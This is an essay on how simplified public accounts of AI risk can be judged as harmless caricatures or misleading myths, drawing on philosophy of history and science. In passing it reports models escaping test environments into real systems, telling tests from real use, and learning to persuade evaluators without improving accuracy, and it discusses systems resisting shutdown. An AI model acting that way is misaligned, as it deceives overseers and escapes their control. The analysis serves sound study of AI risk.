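# Caricature and Myth in Public Explanations of AI Risk

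## What the argument about AI risk says before it is shortened

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will do harm on a large scale, whether because people misuse it, its developers lose control of it, or it slowly changes how economies and governments work. The most extreme form is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Most people learn about the subject through simplifications, which omit, stress or misstate parts of it so that more people can follow. The philosophers Kirsten Walsh and Adrian Currie, writing about how to teach the history of philosophy, used "caricature" for a simplification that leaves understanding intact and "myth" for one that damages it.

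In September 2026 one short statement of the risk travelled unusually far. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was resigning from the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade", as Geo News' *Doomsday tech* (2026) reported. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. A reader learns from the sentence who is worried, about what, and by when. The reader does not learn what kind of AI is in question, what would set it against people, how it would come to be in a position to kill anyone, or what might stop it. Nor is there a probability, since "could" is true of a chance of one in a million and of nine in ten. (Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety executive who replied in support, put the risk at more than 10% over the next decade.)

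### Two premises and four ways out

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) reduces the argument about AI risk to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Extremely powerful" means capable of threatening humanity's survival. "Destroy" covers not only extinction but also a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so complete that people no longer make meaningful choices. It does not cover a world in which AI systems rule but let people run their private lives. The argument concerns a period of a few thousand years.

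Anyone who expects humanity to survive AI must think one of the premises is false. Cappelen and colleagues sort the ways a premise could be false into four "survival stories".

- **Technical plateau.** The science proves too hard, and extremely powerful AI never arrives. Against this stand the money and talent now going into the field, and the prospect of AI systems that improve AI systems.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research. But there is no consensus that the danger is real, the rewards of carrying on are large, and a country or company that stops alone leaves the race to its rivals. A serious accident might change minds, much as the Hindenburg disaster finished the airship.
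- **Alignment.** Powerful AI arrives but has no goal that destroying people would serve. It need not be saintly; indifference would do. The trouble is that AI systems and people will want the same scarce resources, and that a system which simply left humanity alone would be of no use to its makers, who would go back to work and build another.
- **Oversight.** Dangerous systems exist, and people reliably detect and disable them. Every safeguard, however, passes through something fallible, such as a tired supervisor or a switch that sticks, and over thousands of years small risks add up.

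Humanity needs only one of these to come true. The probability of destruction is therefore the probability that all four fail:

P(destruction) = (1 − t) × (1 − c) × (1 − a) × (1 − o)

Here t, c, a and o are the chances of a technical plateau, a cultural plateau, alignment and oversight, each given that the ones before it have failed. Someone who gives each story a 50% chance gets a 6.25% chance of disaster. Chances of 10% each give about 66%, and chances of 90% each give 0.01%. Someone who trusts alignment most, and assigns chances of 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% in that order, gets 21.6%. The inputs are guesses, so the formula can't establish how likely disaster is, but using it requires people to say which story they are relying on.

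The list may also be too short. The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that many superhuman systems might coexist, with the well-behaved ones holding the others in check. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this as a fifth survival story in their reply to critics. They also accept in principle that their method gives an upper bound on the risk, but they doubt that the bound is much too high.

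### Five steps

The second premise packs a great deal into its "if". Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. AI systems surpass people at consequential tasks.
2. People give these systems the autonomy to act.
3. Some of the systems pursue aims that their developers did not intend.
4. Those aims conflict with continued human control.
5. Efforts to correct or stop the systems fail.

Capability, unintended aims and the conflict with human control are chiefly facts about machines, but companies, armies and governments grant the machines autonomy. Correction depends on both the machines and the people in charge of them, because it requires a technical means of stopping a system and somebody with the authority and will to use it.

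Superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, would certainly satisfy the first step. Less capable AI might too. Cappelen and colleagues also consider millions of AI systems of roughly human ability in charge of large parts of the economy and of weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts with evidence up to December 2025, listed projects lasting several days and mathematics that needs new insight as things AI could not yet do. That list is out of date. As of December 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. In the summer of 2026, Fortune reports, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had left testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real systems.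 None of this amounts to the power to overrun humanity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the evidence as bearing on particular component abilities, not on whether current systems could cause a full loss of control.

What a capable AI system can do depends on what people connect it to. An AI agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser, a memory and the ability to run programs, which it uses to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* assesses where such a system operates by how critical the surroundings are, what the system can reach, and what it has permission to do. The same model is less worrying when it answers customer complaints than when it has access to cloud computers on which it could start copies of itself. Restrictions cost money and take time, so competition puts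 pressure on firms to relax them.

The third step requires explaining how developers make a language model, because nobody writes a model's aims into it line by line. A model begins as a network of simple processing units, joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called "weights". In pre-training, the developer has it predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. After each guess, an algorithm shifts the weights a little to make the actual continuation more likely next time. Weeks or months of this on tens of thousands of chips produce a model that has learned grammar, facts and patterns of reasoning, since all of them help with prediction. The second stage includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's training program rewards some outputs and penalises others, making rewarded behaviour more frequent. Sometimes people judge the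 answers, and in mathematics and programming a computer can often check them.

Developers choose the training text and the rewards, but only find out afterwards what the system has learned. Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend. In outer misalignment, the reward is a poor measure of what the developers wanted. In one experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate. In inner misalignment, the reward is sound but the system learns a different aim from it. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Neither failure requires a conscious machine, and *Superintelligence and the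 Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it a common misconception that misaligned AI would have to be conscious to pose a threat.

It takes little for a system to be misaligned in this sense. Thorstad (2026) observes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that a system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned. The argument usually gets from misalignment to a struggle for control through instrumental convergence, the thesis that some means, such as power and survival, serve almost any end, so agents with very different ends will tend to pursue them. For example, a system with any task to finish has some reason to avoid being switched off. But Thorstad points out that three claims are conflated here: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will seek it, and that they will seek it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.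 Only the third yields a catastrophe. Money would help most people with their goals, but most would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. Thorstad adds that language models understand such competing considerations. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons. This is evidence against the idea of a machine too obtuse to understand an instruction, but only weak evidence about how a far more capable agent would act when its task conflicted with its scruples.

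*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) defends this step by arguing that for many open-ended goals, a vast amount of power would be more useful than a moderate amount. Cappelen and colleagues add that systems would have more reason to resist if their owners constantly replaced them and frustrated their goals, which makes this step partly a matter of institutions. Even a general tendency to seek power would not be enough by itself. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) identifies two further premises: that developers will find it difficult to remove the tendency reliably before release, and that superhuman agents that seek power could do catastrophic harm. Of the five steps, this one needs the most further philosophical work.

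A system that resists control still fails if people notice in time and turn it off. They depend on tests to notice such a system, but models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so good behaviour in a test is less reassuring than it used to be. Whether people then turn the system off depends on who is in charge. A company that halts a valuable system bears the loss alone, while everyone benefits, including its competitors. Cappelen and colleagues also argue that as long as AI systems prove safe, researchers will keep making them more powerful, and the old safeguards may not fit the new systems.

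### Misuse and gradual loss of influence

Two other dangers are often called AI risk too, and the arguments for them need fewer of these steps than the argument about misalignment. In deliberate misuse, a user wants something terrible and the system does it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a prominent voice on AI safety, told AFP that over the next year or two the risk from human misuse, such as an AI-enabled terrorist attack, is probably higher than the risk from AI acting on its own. Preventing misalignment does not reduce the risk of misuse and may even increase it, because a system that faithfully carries out human intentions will carry out bad ones as well. *Misalignment or misuse?* therefore treats the two dangers in its title as a dilemma.

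The other danger does not require a malicious person or machine. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could gradually lose their influence, without any coordinated bid for power by AI systems, as machines become the more competitive choice for work, decisions, art and even companionship. Governments now depend on their citizens' labour and taxes, but one funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies enriched by AI could also use their wealth to shape policy and opinion in favour of further replacing people with AI. This could happen without the unintended aims described in step three, but it does depend on rapid progress in AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which is critical of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share.

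The vocabulary makes the dangers easy to confuse. The Singapore Consensus uses "loss of control" both for people passively ceding control and for AI systems actively undermining it, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses only the active kind under that heading. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes losing control of AI systems from losing the ability to influence the world in desired ways, and notes that writers often imply that the first leads to the second without explaining how. These differences matter because preventing one danger can leave another in place. Keeping a model out of terrorists' hands does not change the aims it acquired in training, and a perfectly obedient model could still replace its owner's workers.

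### Omission, emphasis and distortion

All this is too long for a post on X or for most newspaper articles, so anyone who explains the subject to the public has to change the argument. The coin experiment is simple enough to illustrate the three ways of doing so.

Omission leaves out a fact the reader needs. "An AI learned to collect a coin, and then one day it ignored the coin" is true, but the reader isn't told that the coin had always been in the same place in training, which explains the result. Emphasis keeps every fact but changes the proportions. A writer might spend five sentences on the agent heading for an empty corner and half a sentence on the training that sent it there. Distortion, in the narrow sense, replaces something true with something false, as in "the AI decided that it no longer wanted the coin". The agent had not changed its mind. Because the coin was always in that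 spot during training, the researchers had rewarded the agent for going to the spot as well as for going to the coin.

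## How Walsh and Currie separate caricatures from myths

In *Caricatures, Myths, and White Lies*, Walsh and Currie (2015) ask when a teacher may distort the past, and argue for a "tempered respect for the historical facts". They begin with how teachers decide what to omit, emphasise and distort. A journalist retelling the coin experiment makes the same kinds of decisions as a lecturer with twelve weeks to cover the philosophy of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries.

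When teachers simplify by leaving things out, the omissions tend to turn into distortions. Suppose a lecturer tells first-year students that, according to John Locke, people learn everything by observation. Locke did trace all our ideas to experience, but he thought that reasoning about those ideas could then give us certain knowledge, in mathematics and even about the existence of God. Without that qualification, the lecturer's sentence is false, though it may still be the right one for the first week. In *Teaching Early Modern Philosophy*, the introduction to the set of articles that includes Walsh and Currie's, Vanzo (2015) reports their view that introductory teaching cannot succeed without some distortion of this kind. A teacher may distort to help students understand the past, or for a different purpose, such as explaining a distinction that philosophers use today.

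Walsh and Currie classify distortions by their effect on students' understanding of the past. A caricature improves that understanding or leaves it unchanged, while a myth undermines it, even if it has other benefits. Because both are distortions, "myth" has a narrower sense here than in ordinary speech. Most people would call it a myth that an apple hit Isaac Newton on the head. In Walsh and Currie's sense it is probably a caricature, because a student who believes it can still understand Newton's theory of gravity. In a lesson on how scientists make discoveries, it might be a myth, because the student would come away thinking that a bump on the head produced a theory that took twenty years of work.

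### Core truths

Vanzo's summary of the paper describes the same division in terms of content. Research on a historical period identifies a set of core truths, which are facts essential to understanding it. Caricatures retain these truths, while myths distort them. A possible example of a core truth comes from another article in the set, by Tamás Demeter, who argues that eighteenth-century Scottish philosophers regarded the study of nature and the study of morals as a single enterprise with a single method. Demeter thinks any adequate account of these philosophers must note this. The year one of them took up a university post is also a fact, but a student who got it wrong would lose very little understanding of the period.

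Lepoutre (2025), in *Educational Falsehoods*, a defence of some false statements in science communication, draws on the common view that a truth is more central the greater its explanatory reach, meaning how much else in the subject it helps to explain. Lepoutre's example is the "hole" in the ozone layer, which scientists had found to be a severe thinning over the Antarctic rather than a literal hole. The severe depletion of the layer explains, among other things, a higher risk of skin cancer. The fact that the depletion takes the form of thinning explains much less, so a person who pictures a hole has the important part right.

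The two ways of drawing the line can give different results. A lecturer could contradict no core truth and still mislead a class by spending eleven weeks on a side issue. Another could contradict a core truth but mislead no one because the students weren't listening. Walsh and Currie's definitions concern the effect on understanding, which one could establish only by examining the students. Checking a lecture against the research is much easier and, for most purposes, gives a reasonable indication of the effect, though it doesn't establish it.

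A test of this sort also needs a baseline, and the sensible one is what the teacher could have told the same students in the same time. If the baseline were total ignorance, hardly anything would count as a myth, because even someone who has taken a bad course on Descartes and Locke knows more about them than someone who has never heard of either.

### Rationalists and empiricists

Walsh and Currie's own case is the story that frames most undergraduate courses on philosophy between Descartes's *Meditations* (1641) and Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). In this story, philosophers split into two camps over the source of knowledge. Anstey (2012), in *Experimental Philosophy and the Straw Man Problem*, lists the traditional camps as Descartes, Leibniz and Spinoza against Locke, Berkeley and Hume.

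Rationalists such as Descartes held that reason can discover important truths about the world without relying on the senses. Descartes considered a piece of wax that melts by the fire and loses its smell, shape and hardness. We still judge it to be the same wax, so Descartes argued that the mind, not the senses, must grasp what the wax is. Empiricists replied that the mind has only what experience supplies to work with. Locke compared the mind to white paper. Hume proposed that when philosophers use a suspicious term, we should ask which impression the idea behind it came from, and drop the term if there isn't one. Kant then reconciled the two camps by arguing that experience supplies the material of knowledge, while the mind supplies the forms that organise it, such as space, time and causation.

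The story is good for teaching because each philosopher has an opponent. A student who has to say what Hume would reply to Descartes must find the premise on which they disagree, which is a large part of learning to do philosophy. The story also introduces the contrast between knowledge that depends on experience and knowledge that does not, which philosophers still use. It prepares students for Kant, who sorted earlier philosophers in much this way, setting Locke against Leibniz near the end of the *Critique*. Walsh and Currie recognise similar benefits, noting that a distortion of one period may illuminate another and may help students learn philosophical skills and methods.

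The standard story of rationalists and empiricists is poor history, because the labels misdescribe the philosophers they are applied to. Descartes, the supposed champion of pure reason, dissected animals and investigated the rainbow with a glass globe full of water, and Locke thought that morality could be proved in the manner of geometry. The labels were also applied later. According to *Tracking Terms in the Encyclopædia Britannica*, from a blog on early modern philosophy at the University of Otago, "empiricism" was mainly a medical term in the period, for a tradition of physicians that went back to ancient Greece. The story also limits in advance which philosophers seem worth reading. Vanzo reports Demeter's complaint that survey courses leave out natural philosophy, the ancestor of modern science, though many thinkers of the time considered it a central part of philosophy. Sandrine Berges,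 in the same set of articles, recommends giving up the standard narrative because she finds it so difficult to fit women philosophers into it.

Many scholars now reject the narrative, and Walsh and Currie call it a myth. Its errors matter even for beginners. A student who has absorbed the story will expect a book by Descartes to be about the limits of the senses, treat the experiments as a hobby, and assume that earlier philosophers were all leading up to Kant. More reading of the same kind won't help, because the student will sort each new author into a camp.

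### Why the other benefits do not count

Walsh and Currie conclude that making myths is unjustified, even when the myths have the benefits just described. This standard is strict, and a teacher who cares more about reasoning than about seventeenth-century history may well ask why historical accuracy should take priority.

Much of the answer seems to be that the benefits don't require the distortion. A lecturer can present rationalism and empiricism as two positions that anyone might hold, give the best arguments for each, and have the class debate them. The lecturer says nothing false about the past unless they add that philosophers before Kant were divided this way. They can also still prepare students for Kant by saying that he saw earlier philosophers as divided this way, which is true and at least as useful for understanding him as the false claim that they were.

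In some cases, though, the benefit does depend on the falsehood. Perhaps students stay in the course because they enjoy the drama of two warring schools. The teacher is then keeping them enthusiastic by giving them a worse understanding of the past, and they can't yet tell good history from bad, so they have no way of knowing this. That is a decent reason to refuse to use the falsehood in a course that advertises itself as history. It is less persuasive for a course meant only to teach argument, with Descartes and Hume as opponents. But the teacher of such a course could easily tell students that the quarrel is partly staged, and then it would no longer give them a false picture of the period.

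Under Lepoutre's more permissive rule, a falsehood may be worth telling if people learn more from it than they get wrong. But Walsh and Currie could also count a distortion as a caricature if it improves people's understanding of the subject on balance, so the two rules differ less than they seem to. Both weigh gains in understanding against losses. As they stand, neither allows some other benefit, such as persuading an audience to act, to make up for confusion about the subject.

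### A rival division

A lecturer who stops dividing early modern philosophers into rationalists and empiricists still needs some way to organise a twelve-week course. The research group behind the Otago blog, to which Walsh belonged, proposed dividing them by their attitude to experiment instead. Vanzo explains in *ESP* that the self-declared experimental philosophers thought understanding nature, or the human mind, required extensive and systematic use of experiments and observations. They rejected the speculative philosophers' practice of reasoning from principles or hypotheses that lacked broad support in experience. The chemist Robert Boyle and the physicist Robert Hooke put the experimental method into practice. Unlike "rationalist" and "empiricist", the terms "experimental" and "speculative" were in use at the time, and people knowingly joined the experimental movement, which regarded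 Francis Bacon as a hero and Aristotle as an enemy.

On the same blog, Gideon Manning agreed that the old division is no good but objected that the new one repeats its faults. He argued that it overemphasises method, much as the old one overemphasised the theory of knowledge, and that "experimental" has as many meanings as "empiricism" had. Boyle was hard to place in the old division, and Descartes and the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens are hard to place in the new one. Manning added that the new division can still be an idealisation that serves a self-affirming story, even though people at the time used its terms.

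By Walsh and Currie's standard, however, a simplification isn't wrong just because it idealises, since all teaching does. The test is whether the new division gets right the essential facts that the old one got wrong, and listing similar faults in both doesn't settle that. If the thinkers of the period really did care more about how to study nature than about where ideas come from, then overemphasising method is a smaller error than overemphasising the theory of knowledge.

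How a lecturer uses the division between experimental and speculative philosophy also matters. Anstey, who defends it, concedes that Britain had very few speculative philosophers after the 1660s. He can name Thomas Hobbes, Margaret Cavendish and John Sergeant, and finds it hard to think of others. Critics had inferred that the speculative philosopher was a straw man. Anstey replies that the experimental philosophers were attacking a method with a long history, which they could do without many living opponents. This seems right, but a lecturer who turned the division into two new teams of three would still be inventing an evenly matched contest.

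### Gas molecules that never collide

Walsh and Currie take their analogy from Michael Strevens's theory of explanation. A leading example in that theory is the usual explanation of Boyle's gas law, an explanation that contains a blatant falsehood. In *Depth*, a summary of a longer book, Strevens (2011) holds that to understand something is to know the correct explanation of it, and that to explain something is to describe what caused it. The description should include only difference-makers, the factors that settle whether the thing happens at all, and leave out those that merely affect how it happens.

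Strevens finds the difference-makers by removing details from an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* illustrates the procedure with a shattered window. Suppose that at four minutes past three, Anna throws a two-kilogram red brick, which hits a thin pane of glass at eleven metres a second. Together with the laws of physics, these statements entail that the window breaks. We then delete them one at a time. If we delete the colour of the brick or the time of day, the remaining statements still entail that the window breaks, so neither is a difference-maker. We can't delete the speed, because a brick that merely comes to rest against the glass doesn't break it, but we can replace the exact figure with the weaker statement that the brick was moving fast enough to break a pane like that. Once every remaining statement is indispensable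 and as weak as it can be, those statements explain why the window broke.

Rice (2018) summarizes the criterion in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* by saying that a factor makes a difference if the correct causal model no longer entails the phenomenon once that factor is removed. The factor is removed from the model, not from the world. Suppose Ben was standing behind Anna with a second brick, ready to throw it if she missed. The window would then have broken even without Anna's brick. Her brick is still a difference-maker, because Ben never threw his, and a correct model of how this window broke doesn't entail the breaking without hers.

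Boyle's law states that the pressure of a fixed amount of gas at a fixed temperature is inversely proportional to its volume. Squeeze the gas into half the space and the pressure doubles. To explain this, physicists picture the gas as molecules bouncing about in a box. A molecule of mass *m* that hits a wall head-on at speed *v* and bounces straight back gives the wall a push of 2*mv*. If the box has length *L*, the molecule must travel 2*L* before it hits the same wall again, which takes a time of 2*L*/*v*. Its average force on the wall is therefore 2*mv* divided by 2*L*/*v*, or *mv*²/*L*. Pressure is force divided by the area of the wall, and length times area is the volume *V*, so one molecule contributes a pressure of *mv*²/*V*. For *N* molecules, the total pressure *P* satisfies

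*PV* = *N* × *m* × (average of *v*²)

where *v* now stands for each molecule's speed in the direction of the wall. Temperature fixes the average on the right-hand side. As long as the temperature stays the same, then, so does *PV*, which is Boyle's law.

The calculation assumes that every molecule crosses the box without hitting another. In ordinary air, a molecule hits others billions of times a second. The law still holds because a collision only passes momentum from one molecule to another, and on average the wall receives the same push. Collisions therefore fail the removal test, at least in gases at low pressure. If a gas is compressed enough, the size of the molecules and the forces between them begin to matter. It also helps that the law is approximate, because, as *Idealisations in Economics*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, observes, a factor that affects the exact value of a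 quantity may be irrelevant to why the value is roughly what it is.

Physicists could have left collisions out of the account instead of falsely assuming that there are none. They make the assumption partly for simplicity, but Strevens thinks the falsehood also conveys information. Anyone who imagines a box full of flying molecules will expect the collisions to matter. If the explanation didn't mention them, the reader might suppose that the author had forgotten them or planned to discuss them later. By setting the number of collisions at zero, the physicist makes it clear that the law would hold with or without them. Economists who assume perfectly rational buyers, and biologists who assume infinite populations, can be making the same sort of point.

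This works only for readers who know that the assumption is false. A physics student knows that molecules collide, but a first-year philosophy student who hears that Descartes and Locke belonged to opposing schools doesn't realize that anything is wrong with the claim, and so learns nothing about what can safely be ignored. The caricature can still help this student by removing unnecessary detail, but not in the additional way that Strevens describes.

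### From gases to history

In the analogy, core truths correspond to difference-makers. A caricature is like the gas model that leaves out collisions, because what it gets wrong does not affect the explanation. A myth is like an explanation of Boyle's law that gets the motion of the molecules wrong. The analogy is useful even though philosophers dispute the theory behind it. Rice argues that many successful models distort the difference-makers themselves, and a review of Strevens's *Depth* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews criticizes the book for leaving key criteria imprecise.

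The removal test also can't start until someone has said what needs explaining, which is easy to miss in the phrase "understanding the past". The false assumption that gas molecules never collide is harmless in an explanation of Boyle's law. But it would ruin an explanation of why the smell of perfume takes so long to cross a still room when its molecules travel at some two hundred metres a second, because collisions are the main reason for the delay. So it makes little sense to label a statement a caricature or a myth without naming its target question, the question it is supposed to help its audience answer. The two-camp story is a poor answer to "What were philosophers arguing about in 1690?" and a better one to "How did Kant's followers see the past?"

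Walsh and Currie were writing about teaching history, but their distinction applies easily to the coin experiment. If the target question is why the agent went to an empty spot, a writer who changes the coin to a banana distorts the experiment without harming anyone's understanding of it. Saying that the agent had lost interest in the coin is no further from the literal truth, but it hides the role of training, and readers who believe it will look for the remedy in the wrong place.

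### Research and the syllabus

If myths are distortions of core truths, teachers need research to tell them what the core truths are. Vanzo draws a two-way link from the paper: research identifies the truths that teaching ought to preserve, and teaching reflects assumptions about what those truths are. A lecturer who has never asked which facts about the period are essential still makes that choice when setting the reading list. For example, scholars writing about Mary Astell's correspondence with the philosopher John Norris have presented her mainly as his disciple, but Jessica Gordon-Roth and Kendrick point out in the same set of articles that she also steered the discussion and worked out positions of her own. A lecturer who covers Astell in a single week, under Norris's name, adopts the view of her as his disciple without arguing for it.

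The link also means that a respectable simplification can stop being respectable. Many lecturers in 1950 taught the two camps in good faith, because the leading histories did too. The story was no truer then, and by Walsh and Currie's definition it was already a myth, but the lecturers had less reason to know it. Their successors have had decades of criticism to read, but researchers have not agreed on a replacement. Anstey and Manning both think the old division is wrong but disagree about how to redraw it, so a lecturer planning a course must choose between them or spend some of its twelve weeks teaching the disagreement.

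## Whether the distinction works for claims about the future

Walsh and Currie did not apply their distinction to AI risk and might not endorse doing so. The obvious obstacle is that the events in a forecast haven't happened, so nobody can check the forecast against them as a historian can check a lecture on Descartes against what he wrote.

People can understand a risk without knowing how things will turn out, so the obstacle is smaller than it looks. An engineer who shows the residents of a valley a crack in their dam and puts the chance of failure at 30% helps them understand the danger, even if the dam stands for another century. They would learn nothing about dams from someone who said theirs would burst because a dragon lives under it, even if it burst the next day. The residents need to know what the danger depends on, and the engineer can study that now. Much of the argument about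 AI risk also concerns the present. Researchers can investigate how developers train a language model, or why the agent in the coin experiment went to an empty spot, at least as well as historians can investigate the seventeenth century.

Strevens has extended the idea of difference-making from explanation to prediction. He defends the view that people who use a causal model may safely omit or distort the same factors whether they want to explain something or predict it. The colour of Anna's brick, for example, matters as little to a forecaster before she throws it as to someone who explains the broken window afterwards. This is a limited version of a thesis from Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science who held that explaining an event and predicting it take the same argument, and differ only in whether the event has already happened. Hempel's thesis is too broad, because a falling barometer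 is a good basis for predicting a storm but doesn't explain one.

A forecaster has more causes to consider, however. Suppose Anna hits the window 70% of the time, and Ben, who throws only if she misses, is equally accurate. The chance of a broken window is then 91%, but a forecaster who forgets about Ben will put it at 70%. If Anna's brick breaks the window, we can explain the break without mentioning Ben. Similarly, if governments ban the development of powerful AI and humanity survives, historians may be able to explain this without mentioning alignment research. Anyone estimating the risk today has to consider both the possibility of a ban and alignment research.

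### The replacement test

These ideas suggest a test for simplified accounts of AI risk:

1. Decide which question the account should help its audience answer.
2. Replace whatever is false or missing in it with the best available account of that part.
3. See whether the answer changes.

For a given question, a distortion is a caricature if correcting it would leave the answer much the same, and a myth if correcting it would change the answer substantially. The philosophers Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober, whom Rice quotes, proposed a similar criterion for models in evolutionary biology, under which an idealisation is harmless if correcting it would make little difference to the predicted result.

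When a question asks for reasons, the reasons are part of the answer. If the valley's residents hear about the crack in the dam instead of the dragon, they may still conclude that the dam will burst, but they will want to drain the reservoir rather than hire a knight to fight the dragon.

The second step doesn't require a complete and correct account of AI risk, which nobody has. Physicists face the same difficulty, and *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua, 2026) argues that scientists can still check an idealised model against a less idealised one, one assumption at a time. In 1913, for example, Niels Bohr modelled the hydrogen atom as an electron orbiting a nucleus, and calculated its motion with Newton's mechanics, ignoring relativity. Arnold Sommerfeld soon added relativity. The energies barely changed, because the electron moves at less than 1% of the speed of light, so Bohr's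 simplification was good enough for calculating them. But it wasn't good enough for explaining the fine structure of hydrogen's spectrum, the splitting of its lines into closely spaced components, which Sommerfeld's model predicted. This comparison was possible even though Sommerfeld's model was still wrong in other ways, such as treating the proton as having no internal structure, because nobody yet knew what a proton contained.

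The best available account of AI also goes out of date quickly, as did the list of abilities that AI lacked in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

### Five steps with invented numbers

The argument from misalignment to catastrophe has five steps, from AI systems surpassing people to the failure of efforts to correct them. Suppose each step has a probability of 0.8, given that the earlier ones have happened. The numbers in this example are invented and say nothing about the actual risk. The probability of all five is

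0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

Suppose a journalist, short of space, writes as if people will certainly give AI systems the autonomy to act and certainly fail to correct them. Three uncertain steps remain, and their product is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51. Another journalist writes that a machine can't have aims of its own, which sets the probability of the third step, and so the whole product, to zero.

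| How the writer treats the steps | Probability | Above 1%? | More likely than not? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five as uncertain | 0.33 | Yes | No |
| Two as certain | 0.51 | Yes | Yes |
| One as impossible | 0 | No | No |

If the question is whether the danger is worth studying, and any chance above 1% justifies the research, the first journalist's omission is harmless. Replacing the two certainties with probabilities of 0.8 lowers the total from 0.51 to 0.33, which is still far above 1%. If the question is how likely the catastrophe is, the omission is a serious error, because it makes an unlikely catastrophe seem more likely than not. The second journalist's error changes the answer to both questions. Treating a step with a probability of 0.8 as certain makes the total a quarter too high, whereas treating it as impossible makes the total zero. So an unjustified "never" can distort the estimate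 much more than an unjustified "certainly", at least when the steps are likely.

The third question is what people could do about the danger, and a reader's answer depends partly on which steps the writer treats as certain. Halving the chance that correction fails, from 0.8 to 0.4, would halve the risk to about 0.16. A reader of the first journalist's article is unlikely to consider this, because the article presents that failure as inevitable. The two steps the article treats as certain are also the ones that depend most on companies and governments, so the reader may conclude that only engineers can help.

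A reassuring writer can also mislead with the same numbers, by dividing the path to disaster into more steps so that it seems less likely. If the writer splits "correction fails" into "nobody notices in time" and "nobody acts on the warning" and gives each a probability of 0.8, the total falls to 0.26, although nothing in the world has changed. If the whole step had a probability of 0.8, the two parts should multiply to 0.8, so each should be about 0.89.

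Errors can also cancel out. Suppose misuse has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, independent of the five steps. The chance of at least one of the two catastrophes is then about 0.39. A writer who ignores misuse but treats one of the five steps as certain arrives at 0.41, which is nearly right. If an editor corrects only the false certainty, the figure drops to 0.33 and the article becomes less accurate. It is therefore worth correcting an article's faults together as well as one by one.

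### Models that do not come apart

The replacement test assumes that one can replace a faulty part of an account with a better one. *Models Don't Decompose That Way* (Rice, 2019) argues that many of the best scientific models don't allow this. Dividing a model into true and false parts assumes that one can separate the factors that matter in the world from those that don't, and the model's accurate parts from its inaccurate ones. It also assumes that the model is accurate about what matters and inaccurate only about what doesn't. Rice thinks successful models often fail to meet these conditions.

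One of Rice's examples is a model of flowing liquids that consists of dots on a hexagonal grid. Each dot moves in one of six directions to the next point on the grid. When dots meet at a point and their momentum adds up to zero, they turn by 60 degrees. If physicists apply this rule many times to many dots, the dots reproduce much of the large-scale behaviour of real fluids. But real fluids have no grid or dots, and their molecules don't follow the rule, so it is hard to say which part of the model is accurate. Rice also cites the theory of phase transitions, such as boiling, in which physicists assume an infinite number of particles. The mathematics doesn't produce the abrupt change they want to explain with any finite number, so the explanation would fail if they replaced infinity with the true number. By the replacement test, one of the great successes of physics would look like a myth.

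Infinity is probably the easier case. Luo and Chua think recent work has largely answered the worry about it. With as many particles as there are in a kettle, the mathematical curve is smooth but so steep that no instrument could tell it from a jump, so assuming infinitely many particles doesn't change the answer to any question about a real kettle. The grid of dots is harder. Rice defends it by appealing to what physicists call universality, the finding that systems that differ greatly in detail can behave alike on a large scale. That finding justifies the model as a whole, even though no single part of it is accurate.

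A defender of an outlandish story about AI might similarly say that its absurd details don't matter, because machines with very different goals would behave in the same dangerous way. This is the thesis of instrumental convergence, and if it is true in a strong enough form, it justifies the story. But physicists have worked out why the details of a fluid don't matter and have compared the results with real fluids. As Thorstad's criticisms show, the corresponding claim about AI still needs an argument. A writer who uses that claim to excuse the story's details can't also use the story as evidence for the claim.

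Most popular accounts are easier to separate into parts than a physical model, because they consist of a few sentences rather than a set of coupled equations. But Rice's warning still applies where one fact affects several steps. For instance, competition makes companies more likely to give AI systems autonomy and less likely to switch off a profitable one. A writer who leaves out competition therefore changes at least two of the five steps, and an editor who corrects only one of them will get the wrong answer.

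### Useful falsehoods

Some philosophers object that correcting a falsehood can make an explanation worse. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, Catherine Elgin (2022) gives the example of a stream of water breaking into drops as it leaves a tap. Physicists treat the water near the breaking point as a vertical line with no width and ignore gravity. Both assumptions are false, but they help physicists see why very different liquids have the same shape when they break. Elgin argues that a complete description of each drop would hide the reason, even from someone clever enough to follow it, because the details differ from drop to drop.

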